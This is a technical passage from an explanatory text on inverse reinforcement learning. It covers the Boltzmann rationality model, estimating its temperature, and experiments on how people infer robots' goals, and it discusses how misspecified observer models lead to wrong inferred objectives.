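The model can also apply to complete trajectories instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that when actions have predictable results, a trajectory ξ has the probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible trajectories. (They leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

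Ziebart and colleagues show how applying the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories can give different probabilities from applying it to single actions. In their example, three equally good routes lead from one place to another. At the first junction, a driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The action version treats the two roads at the junction as equally good, so it gives route 3 a probability of one half and routes 1 and 2 a quarter each. The trajectory version gives each route a third. The action version can also assign different probabilities to the same routes on the way back, because the forks come in a different order.

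It is possible to rewrite the trajectory version as a rule for single actions, but with *soft* action values. Where an ordinary action value counts the highest value available in the next state, a soft one counts

(1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s′, b)),

which is larger when the next state offers several good actions. A road that leads to two equally good routes gains (log 2)/β, which is just enough to double its odds. The versions therefore differ when some actions leave more good ways to continue than others.

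The two versions differ slightly even in the corridor. If the corridor has no end on the right, a robot heading for A with β = 1 steps left with probability 0.84 in the trajectory version and 0.88 in the action version. If β is below 0.69, the trajectory version can't assign probabilities in this endless corridor. Each extra step multiplies the weight of a route by exp(−β) but roughly doubles the number of routes, so the sum Z becomes infinite. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen in tasks without a time limit, even if every step has a cost.

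They compared the two versions on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under the trajectory version shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. The action version scored 77.3 per cent, so the choice of version made little practical difference there.

The trajectory version has a more serious problem when actions have random results. Ziebart and colleagues handled this case with an approximation that weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or −10 with equal chances, and another always gives −5. Both average −5, but the approximation makes the gamble about 74 times as likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories also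 counts the environment's randomness, and so favours risky actions. Maximising *causal entropy* avoids this, because it counts only the randomness in the robot's own choices, given what has happened so far. When only those choices are random, this gives the 2008 model again, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume either perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model for single actions, or causal entropy.

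### Near-copies of the same option

Luce's rule treats every option as separate, even if some are almost identical. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The model gives each a probability of one half. If the observer's list instead contains three equally good routes on the right, a few centimetres apart, the model gives each of the four routes a probability of one quarter. The probability of going left has fallen from a half to a quarter, although neither the robot nor the obstacle has changed. Bobu and colleagues argue that this problem is common with trajectories, because they form a continuum in which some have many close neighbours and others have few.

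They tested the prediction on people, who chose between routes across a grid on a screen. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. In another group, which saw two additional routes on the right, 41 per cent went left, whereas the Boltzmann model predicted 23 per cent. That group had only 37 members, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Near-copies also lead the observer to infer too much from a choice with few of them and too little from a choice with many. Suppose the robot values one side by 1 more than the other, β = 1, and the observer considers both preferences equally likely. With one route on each side, seeing the robot go left raises the probability that it prefers the left to 0.73. With three routes on the right and one on the left, the same observation raises it to 0.81, while seeing the robot go right raises the probability that it prefers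 the right to only 0.63.

The repair that Bobu and colleagues propose is to divide the weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the trajectories on the list, itself included:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here s measures the similarity of two trajectories and falls as they move apart. In the example, each of the three routes on the right has a total similarity of about 3, so together they get half the probability, and the left gets the other half.

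To use this repair, someone has to choose which features to compare when judging similarity, such as the distance to the obstacle, and a *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly similarity falls as those features differ more. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically, but not the features. They also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a mug, and inferred each person's preferences using different random samples of alternative trajectories. In two of the three tasks, the repair made the conclusions from single demonstrations more consistent across samples. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the conclusions were less consistent than with the ordinary model.

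The repair can also be wrong for a particular robot. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model gave better inferences about choosers that followed it. A software agent that draws commands from a Boltzmann distribution over a list will run a command more often if the list contains it twice, so an observer of that agent should count each copy separately.

A related problem affects the training of language models, where developers often infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding an exact copy of one answer can change the reward that the standard method learns. In its example, three groups of people disagree about answers a, b and c. Against a randomly chosen rival, a wins about 54 per cent of the time and b wins 50 per cent. With a second copy of c, a wins 51 per cent and b wins 55 per cent, because b beats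 c more often than a does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a repair that also relies on weights and is robust to near-copies if people's preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one.

### Estimating β

If the observer knows the objective, the natural estimate of β is the value that makes the robot's actions most probable. Suppose the observer knows that a robot is heading for A, and it gets there by taking eight steps to the left and two to the right. In the action version, the robot steps left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). These ten steps are most probable when that probability is 0.8, so exp(2β) = 4 and β is about 0.69.

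Ten steps are not much evidence, however, and the conclusions depend heavily on β. The table shows how well other values of β fit the same ten steps. The last column gives the final odds of A over B for an observer who didn't know the goal and initially considered both equally likely.

| β | Steps towards the goal | Probability of the record if the goal is A, compared with the best fit | Final odds for A |
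|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.15 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.57 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 1 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.51 | 1.8 million to 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04 | 26 billion to 1 |

The β values 0.3 and 1.2 each fit about half as well as the best value, so the observer has little reason to reject either, yet their final odds differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. Every row also assumes that a robot heading for B would be as reliable as one heading for A. If the observer instead fits β separately for each goal, the best fit for B is β = 0, which describes a robot that wandered to A by chance. The record is then only about seven times as probable under A as under B.

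Overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. If the true value is 0.69, the robot takes its first step in the wrong direction one time in five. After a wrong step, an observer who uses β = 0.69 assigns probability 0.8 to the wrong goal, which is the right amount of doubt. An observer who uses β = 2 assigns it probability 0.98.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. When the chooser makes a mistake, the probability the model gives that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the chooser never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones for every β, so a low value only slows the inference. In simulations, the researchers estimated β by asking the chooser to pursue four known objectives and observing five responses to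 each. This worked almost as well as knowing the true β and, when the chooser made many mistakes, much better than a default of 1. The study was of people, but a developer who can give a robot a known objective could calibrate the robot's β in the same way.

Bajgar and colleagues also tried every combination of four true and four assumed values of rationality in small grid environments. They too found it better to assume slightly too little rationality than too much, and the advantage was clearest when there were few demonstrations.

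### Why β and the scale of the reward are inseparable

The formula contains only the product of β and Q. If both β and the size of the rewards are unknown, an observer can infer only their product from a robot's choices, however much data there is, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also notes. For example, a corridor robot with β = 0.69 that loses 1 for each step behaves the same as a robot with β = 0.35 that loses 2. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where observers cannot tell a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

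The estimate of 0.69 was possible only because the observer knew that each step had a reward of −1. In the park, the observer can learn from counting mistakes that grass is three times as bad as paving, but can't tell whether the rewards are large and β is low or the rewards are small and β is high. This ambiguity matters if the observer wants to compare the competence of two robots, or to use a β from one task in another where the rewards may be in different units, but not if the observer only wants to predict the robot's routes through the park.

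Virk and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the vector of reward weights has a known magnitude. If the assumed magnitude is wrong by some factor, their temperature estimate is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are still correct.

### How current methods choose β

Many researchers still fix β in advance. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work usually set it to 1 or chose a value by rule of thumb. Bajgar and colleagues report that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify β. Their own method does too, and they leave learning β to future work. Villin and colleagues assume a known temperature in their main results, and show that a wrong one adds an error proportional to how suboptimal it makes the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard approach for several demonstrators,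 which gives each a β based on how suboptimal they are assumed to be and fixes it before fitting the reward.

Other methods learn β along with the reward. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) groups trajectories by reward and temperature, and keeps the rewards on a standard scale so that differences in one are not confused with differences in the other. If a method assumes one temperature for everyone, a difference in randomness can appear as a difference in preferences. On 140 migration records from 79 white storks, a standard criterion that penalises complexity favoured four reward functions and three temperatures. TRAIL-IRL does not require labels showing which bird made which journey, whereas the earlier IRLEED (2025) estimates a separate rationality for each demonstrator and requires a record of who produced each trajectory.

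A third approach allows one chooser to have more than one β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) models people's comparisons of a language model's answers, and lowers β for the comparisons that a cognitive bias is likely to affect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because a person who demonstrates the task may neglect some features. A neglected feature can look like one that the person does not care about. The robot therefore asks for more demonstrations in which the person attends to that feature, and assigns that feature a higher β.

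## Do people watching a robot infer its objective in this way?

The people watching a robot are often passengers, pedestrians or co-workers, who don't calculate probabilities as they watch. But when people only have to judge where something is heading, their answers come close to what Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model would give. The match is looser when they have to work out how a robot trades one thing off against another.

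### Infants expect efficient movement

People start to read goals from movement before they can talk. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists time their gaze to learn what they expect. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large one by jumping over an obstacle. Once nine-month-olds were used to this, the experimenters took the obstacle away. The infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it moved straight to the large one, although they had seen the jump before. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest route to the same place.

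*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) found that twelve-month-olds can identify an agent's goal and judge whether its actions are a rational way to reach it. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review such detour experiments with infants from 6 to 12 months old. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports that infants who knew any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could infer the third. Inferring the goal from the surroundings and the action is a small case of IRL.

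An infant can do this without any idea of what goes on in the agent's mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: to get to the other side, or because it wanted to be there. The first mentions only an outcome, and the paper argues that infants begin with such explanations and later extend them to beliefs and desires. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that an agent has planned its actions to get the most benefit.

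### Inverse planning in adults

Baker and colleagues call the adult version of this inference *inverse planning*. They tested whether the Boltzmann model for single actions could predict it. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at certain points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and rated which of two routes the dot was more likely to take from a new starting point.

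The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. All four used the Boltzmann model and penalised each step, but they allowed different goals. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
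| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| A goal that may change at every step, so only the latest one counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment, because on most paths the latest step is enough to show where the dot is going. The models' predictions diverged in mazes where a wall had a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest steps were equally consistent with both. A dot heading for B would have saved time by using the gap. If the dot then turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds, whereas the model with one fixed goal still favoured A.

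Suppose that a robot in the corridor with β = 1 takes three steps to the left and then three to the right, returning to 0. An observer who assumes a fixed goal again gives A and B equal probability. An observer who allows a one-in-ten chance that the goal switches between A and B before each new step gives B a probability of 0.97.

No single set of candidate goals was best in all three experiments. The best-fitting β varied too, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that β was low in the second experiment partly because they had told participants that scientists were unsure how the agents decided where to go, though the task was also harder. If that is right, what people hear about a robot's competence will affect what they infer from its movements.

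These correlations are impressive, but they describe average ratings, not any one person's reasoning. The participants could also see the whole maze, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were labelled. They had to infer a destination, which is much simpler than working out how much risk a car will take to save time.

### A car that shows people how it drives

Huang and colleagues studied that harder inference. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane motorway with one other vehicle, and its reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. To demonstrate its driving, the car chose up to ten of 21,216 possible traffic situations, one at a time. Each choice was the situation that would most increase a viewer's belief in the true weights, according to a model of how the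 viewer learns.

The exact-inference model assumes that a viewer expects the robot to act perfectly optimally. Such a viewer could eliminate every wrong set of weights after one demonstration, since each would have produced a trajectory at least slightly different from the one shown. But people can't detect such slight differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which a candidate set of weights is kept if its best trajectory is close to the demonstrated one. They combined two kinds of update with three measures of distance.

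One update keeps a candidate if the distance is below a threshold and otherwise eliminates it. The other never eliminates a candidate, but makes it exponentially less likely as the distance grows. The distance itself can be

- the difference in reward between the two trajectories, judged by the candidate's own weights;
- the average physical distance between the car's positions on the two trajectories; or
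- zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

The last measure gives the same model whichever update is used, so there are five distinct models. The reward measure with the gradual update is equivalent to the Boltzmann model for whole trajectories.

The delivery robot in the park shows how the measures can disagree. At the first junction, the robot took 6 paved cells instead of a short cut over 2 paved and 2 grass cells. Under the candidate weights −1 for paving and −1.9 for grass, the short cut is slightly better, with a total of −5.8 against −6, so exact inference eliminates the candidate. An observer who compares rewards hardly doubts it, because the difference is only 0.2. An observer who compares positions may reject it, because the robot visibly went a different way.

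Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who correctly answered an attention-check question. Each participant watched the demonstrations chosen under one of the models. Then, for each of six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories they thought best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating was scored as positive if the answer was correct and negative if it was wrong.

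The model that used physical distance and a threshold produced the most successful demonstrations, which led to significantly better scores than the single demonstration chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked this model for the comparison after seeing that it had done best, and most of the other models hardly improved on exact inference. The number of demonstrations had almost no relation to performance (r = 0.03).

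Demonstrations chosen with the reward measure did worst among the approximate models, which counts against the Boltzmann model as a description of human observers. But the effect of the distance measure was only marginal (p = 0.07), and the test was indirect, because it compared how well people learned from demonstrations that suited each model, not how they reasoned. The result may also be compatible with the good fit that Baker and colleagues found. In a maze, anyone can see how much longer a detour is and so judge correctly whether a path is wasteful, whereas a car's reward depends on five weighted features that observers can't see on the screen.

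### Seeing one strategy can be worse than seeing neither

In each kind of informative situation, the car had two strategies. When it had to change lanes, for example, it could speed up and merge ahead of the other car or slow down and merge behind it. People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it, but those who had seen only the other strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. Apparently, someone who watched the car merge ahead concluded that it always merges ahead.

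An observer using IRL would not reach that conclusion. If a car merges ahead of another car once, that is evidence that its objective rewards efficiency, but an observer who inferred trade-offs would still expect it to brake if the gap were too small.

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues counted the examples of the strategy that a test required. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite strategy as a negative number. This count correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). They devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation isn't an independent test of that pattern.

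A follow-up with new participants tested whether showing every strategy would help. The comparison group of 28 people saw eight randomly chosen situations, as a passenger might on ordinary trips. Demonstrations chosen with the best learner model alone did not significantly improve on this (p = 0.23), and neither did random situations that covered all the strategies (p = 0.159). Demonstrations that were chosen with the model and also covered all the strategies did significantly improve on it (p = 0.049), though this p-value was not corrected for the number of comparisons.

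Huang and colleagues conclude that IRL alone does not capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behaviour. People may partly copy what they have seen, or consider features the researchers left out. They may also work in two stages, first deciding which strategy the robot will use and then picking the most likely trajectory within it. If so, a person who has never seen a strategy has no reason to consider it.

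### Do people infer rewards or copy actions?

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 participants how two simulated robots behave and asked them to explain their predictions. One robot delivered packages, avoided mud and could pass through recharging stations, and the other could pick up a skateboard to travel with less effort. Coloured shapes stood in for the objects so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about things like mud.

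Twenty-five of the participants had to give reasons for their answers. Fifteen reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and one wrote of "testing my theory of green's value". Only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The rest mainly restated the task, said how confident they felt or gave other answers. Those who reasoned about rewards tended to predict the robots best, but none of the other groups had more than four members, so chance could explain the difference. Asking for reasons may also have encouraged participants to look for them.

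How much people infer a robot's rewards rather than copy its actions probably depends on the task. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave 147 people short summaries of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict what it would do in other states. One agent moved around a grid, and another chose drugs for simulated HIV patients. Some summaries suited a learner who infers rewards, and others one who imitates the agent's actions in similar states. People used different methods in different settings, and a summary that matched their method sometimes improved their predictions. Lage and colleagues had expected reward inference to be harder in the medical task because its dynamics are more complex. An observer who doesn't know what an action leads to can still copy it, but can't work out which rewards would justify it.

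Even people who infer rewards need help with the details. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose demonstrations based on what the learner would otherwise have expected the robot to do. For instance, if a robot takes a two-step detour around mud, a person who expected it to drive straight through learns that its objective penalises mud at least as much as two extra steps. These demonstrations improved people's predictions about the trade-offs shown last, but worsened their predictions about the ones shown first.

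Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore added tests. They compared three ways of teaching 206 people, with the same median number of demonstrations and tests in each. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took tests and was given the right answers. A third had all of this, plus further demonstrations and tests on whatever they had got wrong. The researchers scored each predicted route by how much less reward it would earn than the robot's best route. The average loss was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full programme, a reduction of 43 per cent. With tests and answers but no further instruction, it was 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either.

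The losses were larger for the skateboard robot (0.45) than for the delivery robot (0.18). To predict whether a robot will fetch a skateboard, a person has to weigh the distance to the skateboard against the distance that remains afterwards. Lee and colleagues also asked participants whether they felt they understood the robot. The answers did not differ significantly between the three teaching methods, although the quality of the predictions did, so a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone has inferred the objective correctly.

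Explanations can mislead people as well. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of an arcade-game agent's decisions and chose which of four goals it was pursuing. With one explanation method, SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, people most often answered that it was to eat dots. Random guessing would have spread the answers more evenly, so the explanations seem to have led people towards particular wrong goals.

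### Do people attribute goals to robots as they do to humans?

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Their results therefore show how people infer the goal of something they already regard as an agent, but a person who meets a robot has to decide whether to regard it as one.

People seem to infer a robot's objective this way readily. Baker and colleagues cite research in which adults saw mental states in simple moving shapes, even when told not to. Infants also attribute goals to unfamiliar objects unprompted, based on how the objects move or look. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, mentions several theorists' proposal that infants rely on cues in the motion itself. A robot's motion could provide such cues too.

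*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected 264 statements from people who watched software agents learn a task. Of these, 23 were about the agent's goals, such as "It is trying to avoid the ice", 36 were about what it knew, 50 were about how it made decisions and 18 were about how it learned. So the observers talked about the agents much as they might talk about people.

That doesn't establish that people infer the same goal from the same movement whether a robot or a human makes it. Testing this would require showing people identical actions by both, and none of these experiments did so. People could interpret both as goal-directed and still infer different goals, because they may expect a robot to differ from a human in which goals it could have, how reliably it acts and what it can do.

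A particular problem is that people often don't know what a robot can physically do. If a robot leaves a box on the shelf, the box may not be part of its objective, or the robot may be unable to lift it. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had a robot and a person collect shopping together, each unable to pick up certain items. In experiments with 28 people, teams earned more reward when the robot estimated what the person believed about its abilities and had an incentive to correct those beliefs.

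### Observing a robot without an algorithm

A passenger who has seen the car merge ahead several times would learn more from seeing what it does when the gap is too small than from seeing another merge. Predicting what the robot will do before it acts and then checking the prediction also helps, because this exposes mistakes that people would miss if they relied on feeling that they understood the robot.

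When a wrong inference could do serious harm, the person can record the robot's choices and use a program to compare thousands of candidate objectives, without generalising from one merge that a car always merges ahead. The program still needs a model of the robot's behaviour, and evidence that people reason roughly as the Boltzmann model predicts doesn't show that a robot acts that way.

The most accurate model of a robot will not necessarily help a designer predict what bystanders will conclude about its objective, because they may judge by how a movement looks or generalise from the one strategy they have seen. Most observers can misidentify the objective even when the robot does exactly what that objective requires.

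## Which departures from optimality lead the observer to the wrong objective?

Systematic mistakes by the robot lead the observer to the wrong objective if the observer treats them as random. Because these mistakes all point in the same direction, further observation makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Random mistakes slow the observer down, but further observation corrects for them.

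Suppose the robot in the corridor is heading for B, but its map wrongly shows a direct passage to B at −3. According to this map, B is four steps away through the passage and six along the corridor, so the robot takes three steps left. When it reaches −3, a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 and the correct map gives odds of 403 to 1 in favour of A, as it would for any robot at that position.

A robot with the right map that followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would walk left three times on its way to B in only about one of every 590 attempts. Over many attempts, its correct steps would far outnumber its mistakes. The robot with the false map walks left every time, so if someone puts it back at 0 ten times without correcting the map, and the observer sees only the walk to −3 each time, the odds for A reach about 10²⁶ to 1.

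The observer could guard against this by allowing for the possibility that the robot has the false map. A robot with the false map heading for B steps left with probability 0.88, the same as a robot with the right map heading for A. Suppose the observer thinks that one in ten robots bound for B has the false map. After three steps to the left, the odds for A are then about 10 to 1 instead of 403 to 1, and repeating the same walk with the same robot can't raise them above 10 to 1. To learn more, the observer has to see whether the robot walks on at −3 or tries to enter the passage.

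### Where the observer's model can go wrong

A false map is one of several mismatches that can have this effect, and a short planning horizon is another. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in a small grid of ice with holes in it and two rewards, one near the bottom and one near the top. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom reward, because the top one is too far away to affect its plans. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, but the agent would have gone the same way however large the top reward was.

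An agent can have false beliefs about probabilities as well as about the map. In the same grid, each move has a one-in-five chance of sending the agent sideways. A rational agent next to a hole steps away from it whatever the rewards are, while an optimistic agent risks heading for the larger reward. An observer who assumes that the agent judges the risk correctly may conclude that the reward is large enough to justify the risk.

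The discount rate matters whenever the robot chooses between a sooner and a later reward. Suppose it can collect a reward of 5 now or 8 after three steps. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 8 × 0.8³, or about 4.1, so the robot takes the 5. An observer who assumes perfect optimality with γ = 0.9 infers that the later reward is at most 5/0.9³, or about 6.9. Some agents' choices don't fit any value of γ. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of evidence that people discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over short delays and much less over long ones.

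The robot may also have different options from those the observer assumes. Suppose the passage at −3 exists but is missing from the observer's map. A robot heading for B then walks left three times without making any mistake, and the observer still gives A odds of 403 to 1. The observer can also make the opposite error and include options the robot doesn't have. At the first junction in the park, the observer inferred from the robot's choice of paving that a grass cell is at least twice as bad as a paved one. If a fence blocked the short cut, the choice was forced and is no evidence about grass. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors to be catastrophic in some cases.

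Finally, the true objective may be missing from the observer's candidates. Suppose the delivery robot's objective ignores grass, and instead gives every cell a penalty of 1 and steep cells an extra penalty of 2. If all the grass in the park is on slopes, each grass cell has a penalty of 3, and the robot makes the same choices at both junctions as one whose objective penalises grass. An observer whose candidate objectives distinguish only paving from grass will predict its routes through this park perfectly. In a flat park, the observer will expect the robot to go round the lawns, but it will drive straight across them.

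The robot is optimal in three of these examples: the hidden passage, the fence and the slopes. The observer infers the wrong objective because its model doesn't match the robot, and either the robot or the model can be the source of such a mismatch.

### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan and colleagues measured how much various biases impair an observer's inference of the chooser's reward. They used simulated choosers because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward against the person's true one. They call the choosers human, but each was a planning program with a known reward, so the results apply at least as directly to robots.

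A rational program calculates the value V of each state by repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrationality by altering parts of this formula.

| Part of the formula | What they changed | Resulting bias |
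|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Replaced it with a Boltzmann average | Random errors in choice |
| The probabilities P | Made likely outcomes seem even more likely | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities P | Made good or bad outcomes seem more likely | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Took logarithms of gains and losses, and gave losses their own weight | Loss aversion and insensitivity to large amounts |
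| The sum of present and future reward | Replaced it with a maximum | Concern for the best moment instead of the total |
| The discounting | Lowered γ, stopped after a few updates, or made the discounting hyperbolic | Three forms of short-sightedness |

They first tested the programs in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. An observer who knew the program's bias watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, then applied Bayes' rule exactly to 64 candidate rewards. The score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward, so lower is better.

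With enough data, every kind of irrationality except the one based on logarithms had at least one setting that gave the observer a better score than the rational program did. The researchers had expected the rational program's objective to be the easiest to infer. After 30 steps, the observer scored best with a strongly optimistic program and second best with one that greatly underestimated its control, treating all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely.

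These biases help because they make the agent's behaviour depend more on its reward. In the ice grid, for example, a rational agent takes a detour round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward is 1 or 0. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is 1, but not if it is 0. An observer who knows about the short horizon can therefore tell the two cases apart, which is impossible from watching the rational agent.

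Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a merging car had one of four possible rewards. The observer's log loss was 0.69 when the car planned three steps ahead, 0.82 with five steps, and 1.38 with seven, which is almost the same as the score for guessing among four equally likely rewards. The car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards. With the shorter horizons, it left the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed. A developer who can set a robot's planning horizon might be able to use this effect by shortening the horizon during a test.

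All these benefits require the observer to know the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the inference became much worse, both in the random environments and in the driving simulator. The loss from using the wrong model was far greater than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior, because log loss heavily penalises confident errors. In the corridor, an observer who keeps the prior has a log loss of 0.69, while one who gives A odds of 403 to 1 when the goal is B has a log loss of 6.

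However, the observer's model of the bias does not have to be exact to help. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better, whether the observer assumed a low γ when the program had a short horizon or the reverse. But the environments were small, and the observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased robot than from a rational one.

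### A robot that is still learning

A learning robot makes mistakes that gradually disappear. If the observer treats its early trials as settled choices, it will infer preferences that are too weak. Suppose a robot has two actions, one better than the other by 2, and picks between them at random for the first 100 trials. It then behaves like a Boltzmann robot with β = 1 and takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. After another 100 trials it has taken the better action 69 per cent of the time overall, and an observer who pools all the trials infers a difference of only 0.8. After 10,000 trials the estimate is 1.96, because the random trials are now a small share of the total.

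In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer about the objective of a robot that is still learning. Only the robot sees the rewards it earns, so the observer has to rely on its actions. They considered two kinds of learner, and what the observer can infer differs between them.

One is a *no-regret* learner. Its regret after T choices is the total it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the total it earned. The learner is no-regret if its average regret per choice shrinks to zero as T grows. For instance, if its regret is at most √T, then after 10,000 choices its regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per choice.

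The observer can learn the best action from this robot by guessing at each step that the robot's previous action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, somebody who acted on these guesses would have a regret at most 1 higher than the robot's, so their total regret in the example would be at most 101. In an environment with several states, the observer does the same separately for each state, and the extra regret is at most the number of states.

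But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a learner that takes the first action every time. It has no regret whether the first action earns 1 and the others earn nothing, or all the actions earn the same. Its record is identical in both cases, so any estimate of this difference will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the record is. The robot is allowed to stop trying inferior actions, and once it does, its behaviour doesn't depend on how inferior they are.

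The other kind of learner has an estimate of each action's reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the estimates in place of the true rewards. Its estimates converge to the true rewards over time. It reveals more because it never stops taking inferior actions, and takes the slightly inferior ones more often than the very inferior ones. The observer counts how often the robot has taken each action and inverts the formula:

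estimated reward of a − estimated reward of b = (1/β) × log(number of times a / number of times b).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if every action's frequency stays above some fixed positive value. If the error in the robot's own estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t choices, the observer's error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weaker when the robot rarely takes some action, because the observer then has few examples of it. The observer must also know β and fix the zero point of the rewards by convention, for example by specifying their sum.

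A robot that learns to stop making mistakes reveals less about its objective than one that keeps making them at a fixed β. The Boltzmann learner's average regret never reaches zero unless all the actions are equally good.

Neither result covers a robot that has stopped learning while it still has a false belief. In the corridor, a robot that updates its map when it finds a wall where it expected a passage turns round and walks nine steps to B. The odds end up at about 160,000 to 1 for B, so an observer who waits long enough reaches the right answer. If the robot never updates its map and someone keeps returning it to the start, the observer's mistake is not corrected in this way.

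### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a general test for whether a departure is harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Let f be the observer's model of the robot's behaviour and g the process that really produces the robot's actions. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the robot's objective is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The model is *misspecified* if f and g differ. It is *robust* to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. The definition also requires that R′ be equivalent to R when the model is correct, and that the model be able to account for every policy g can produce.

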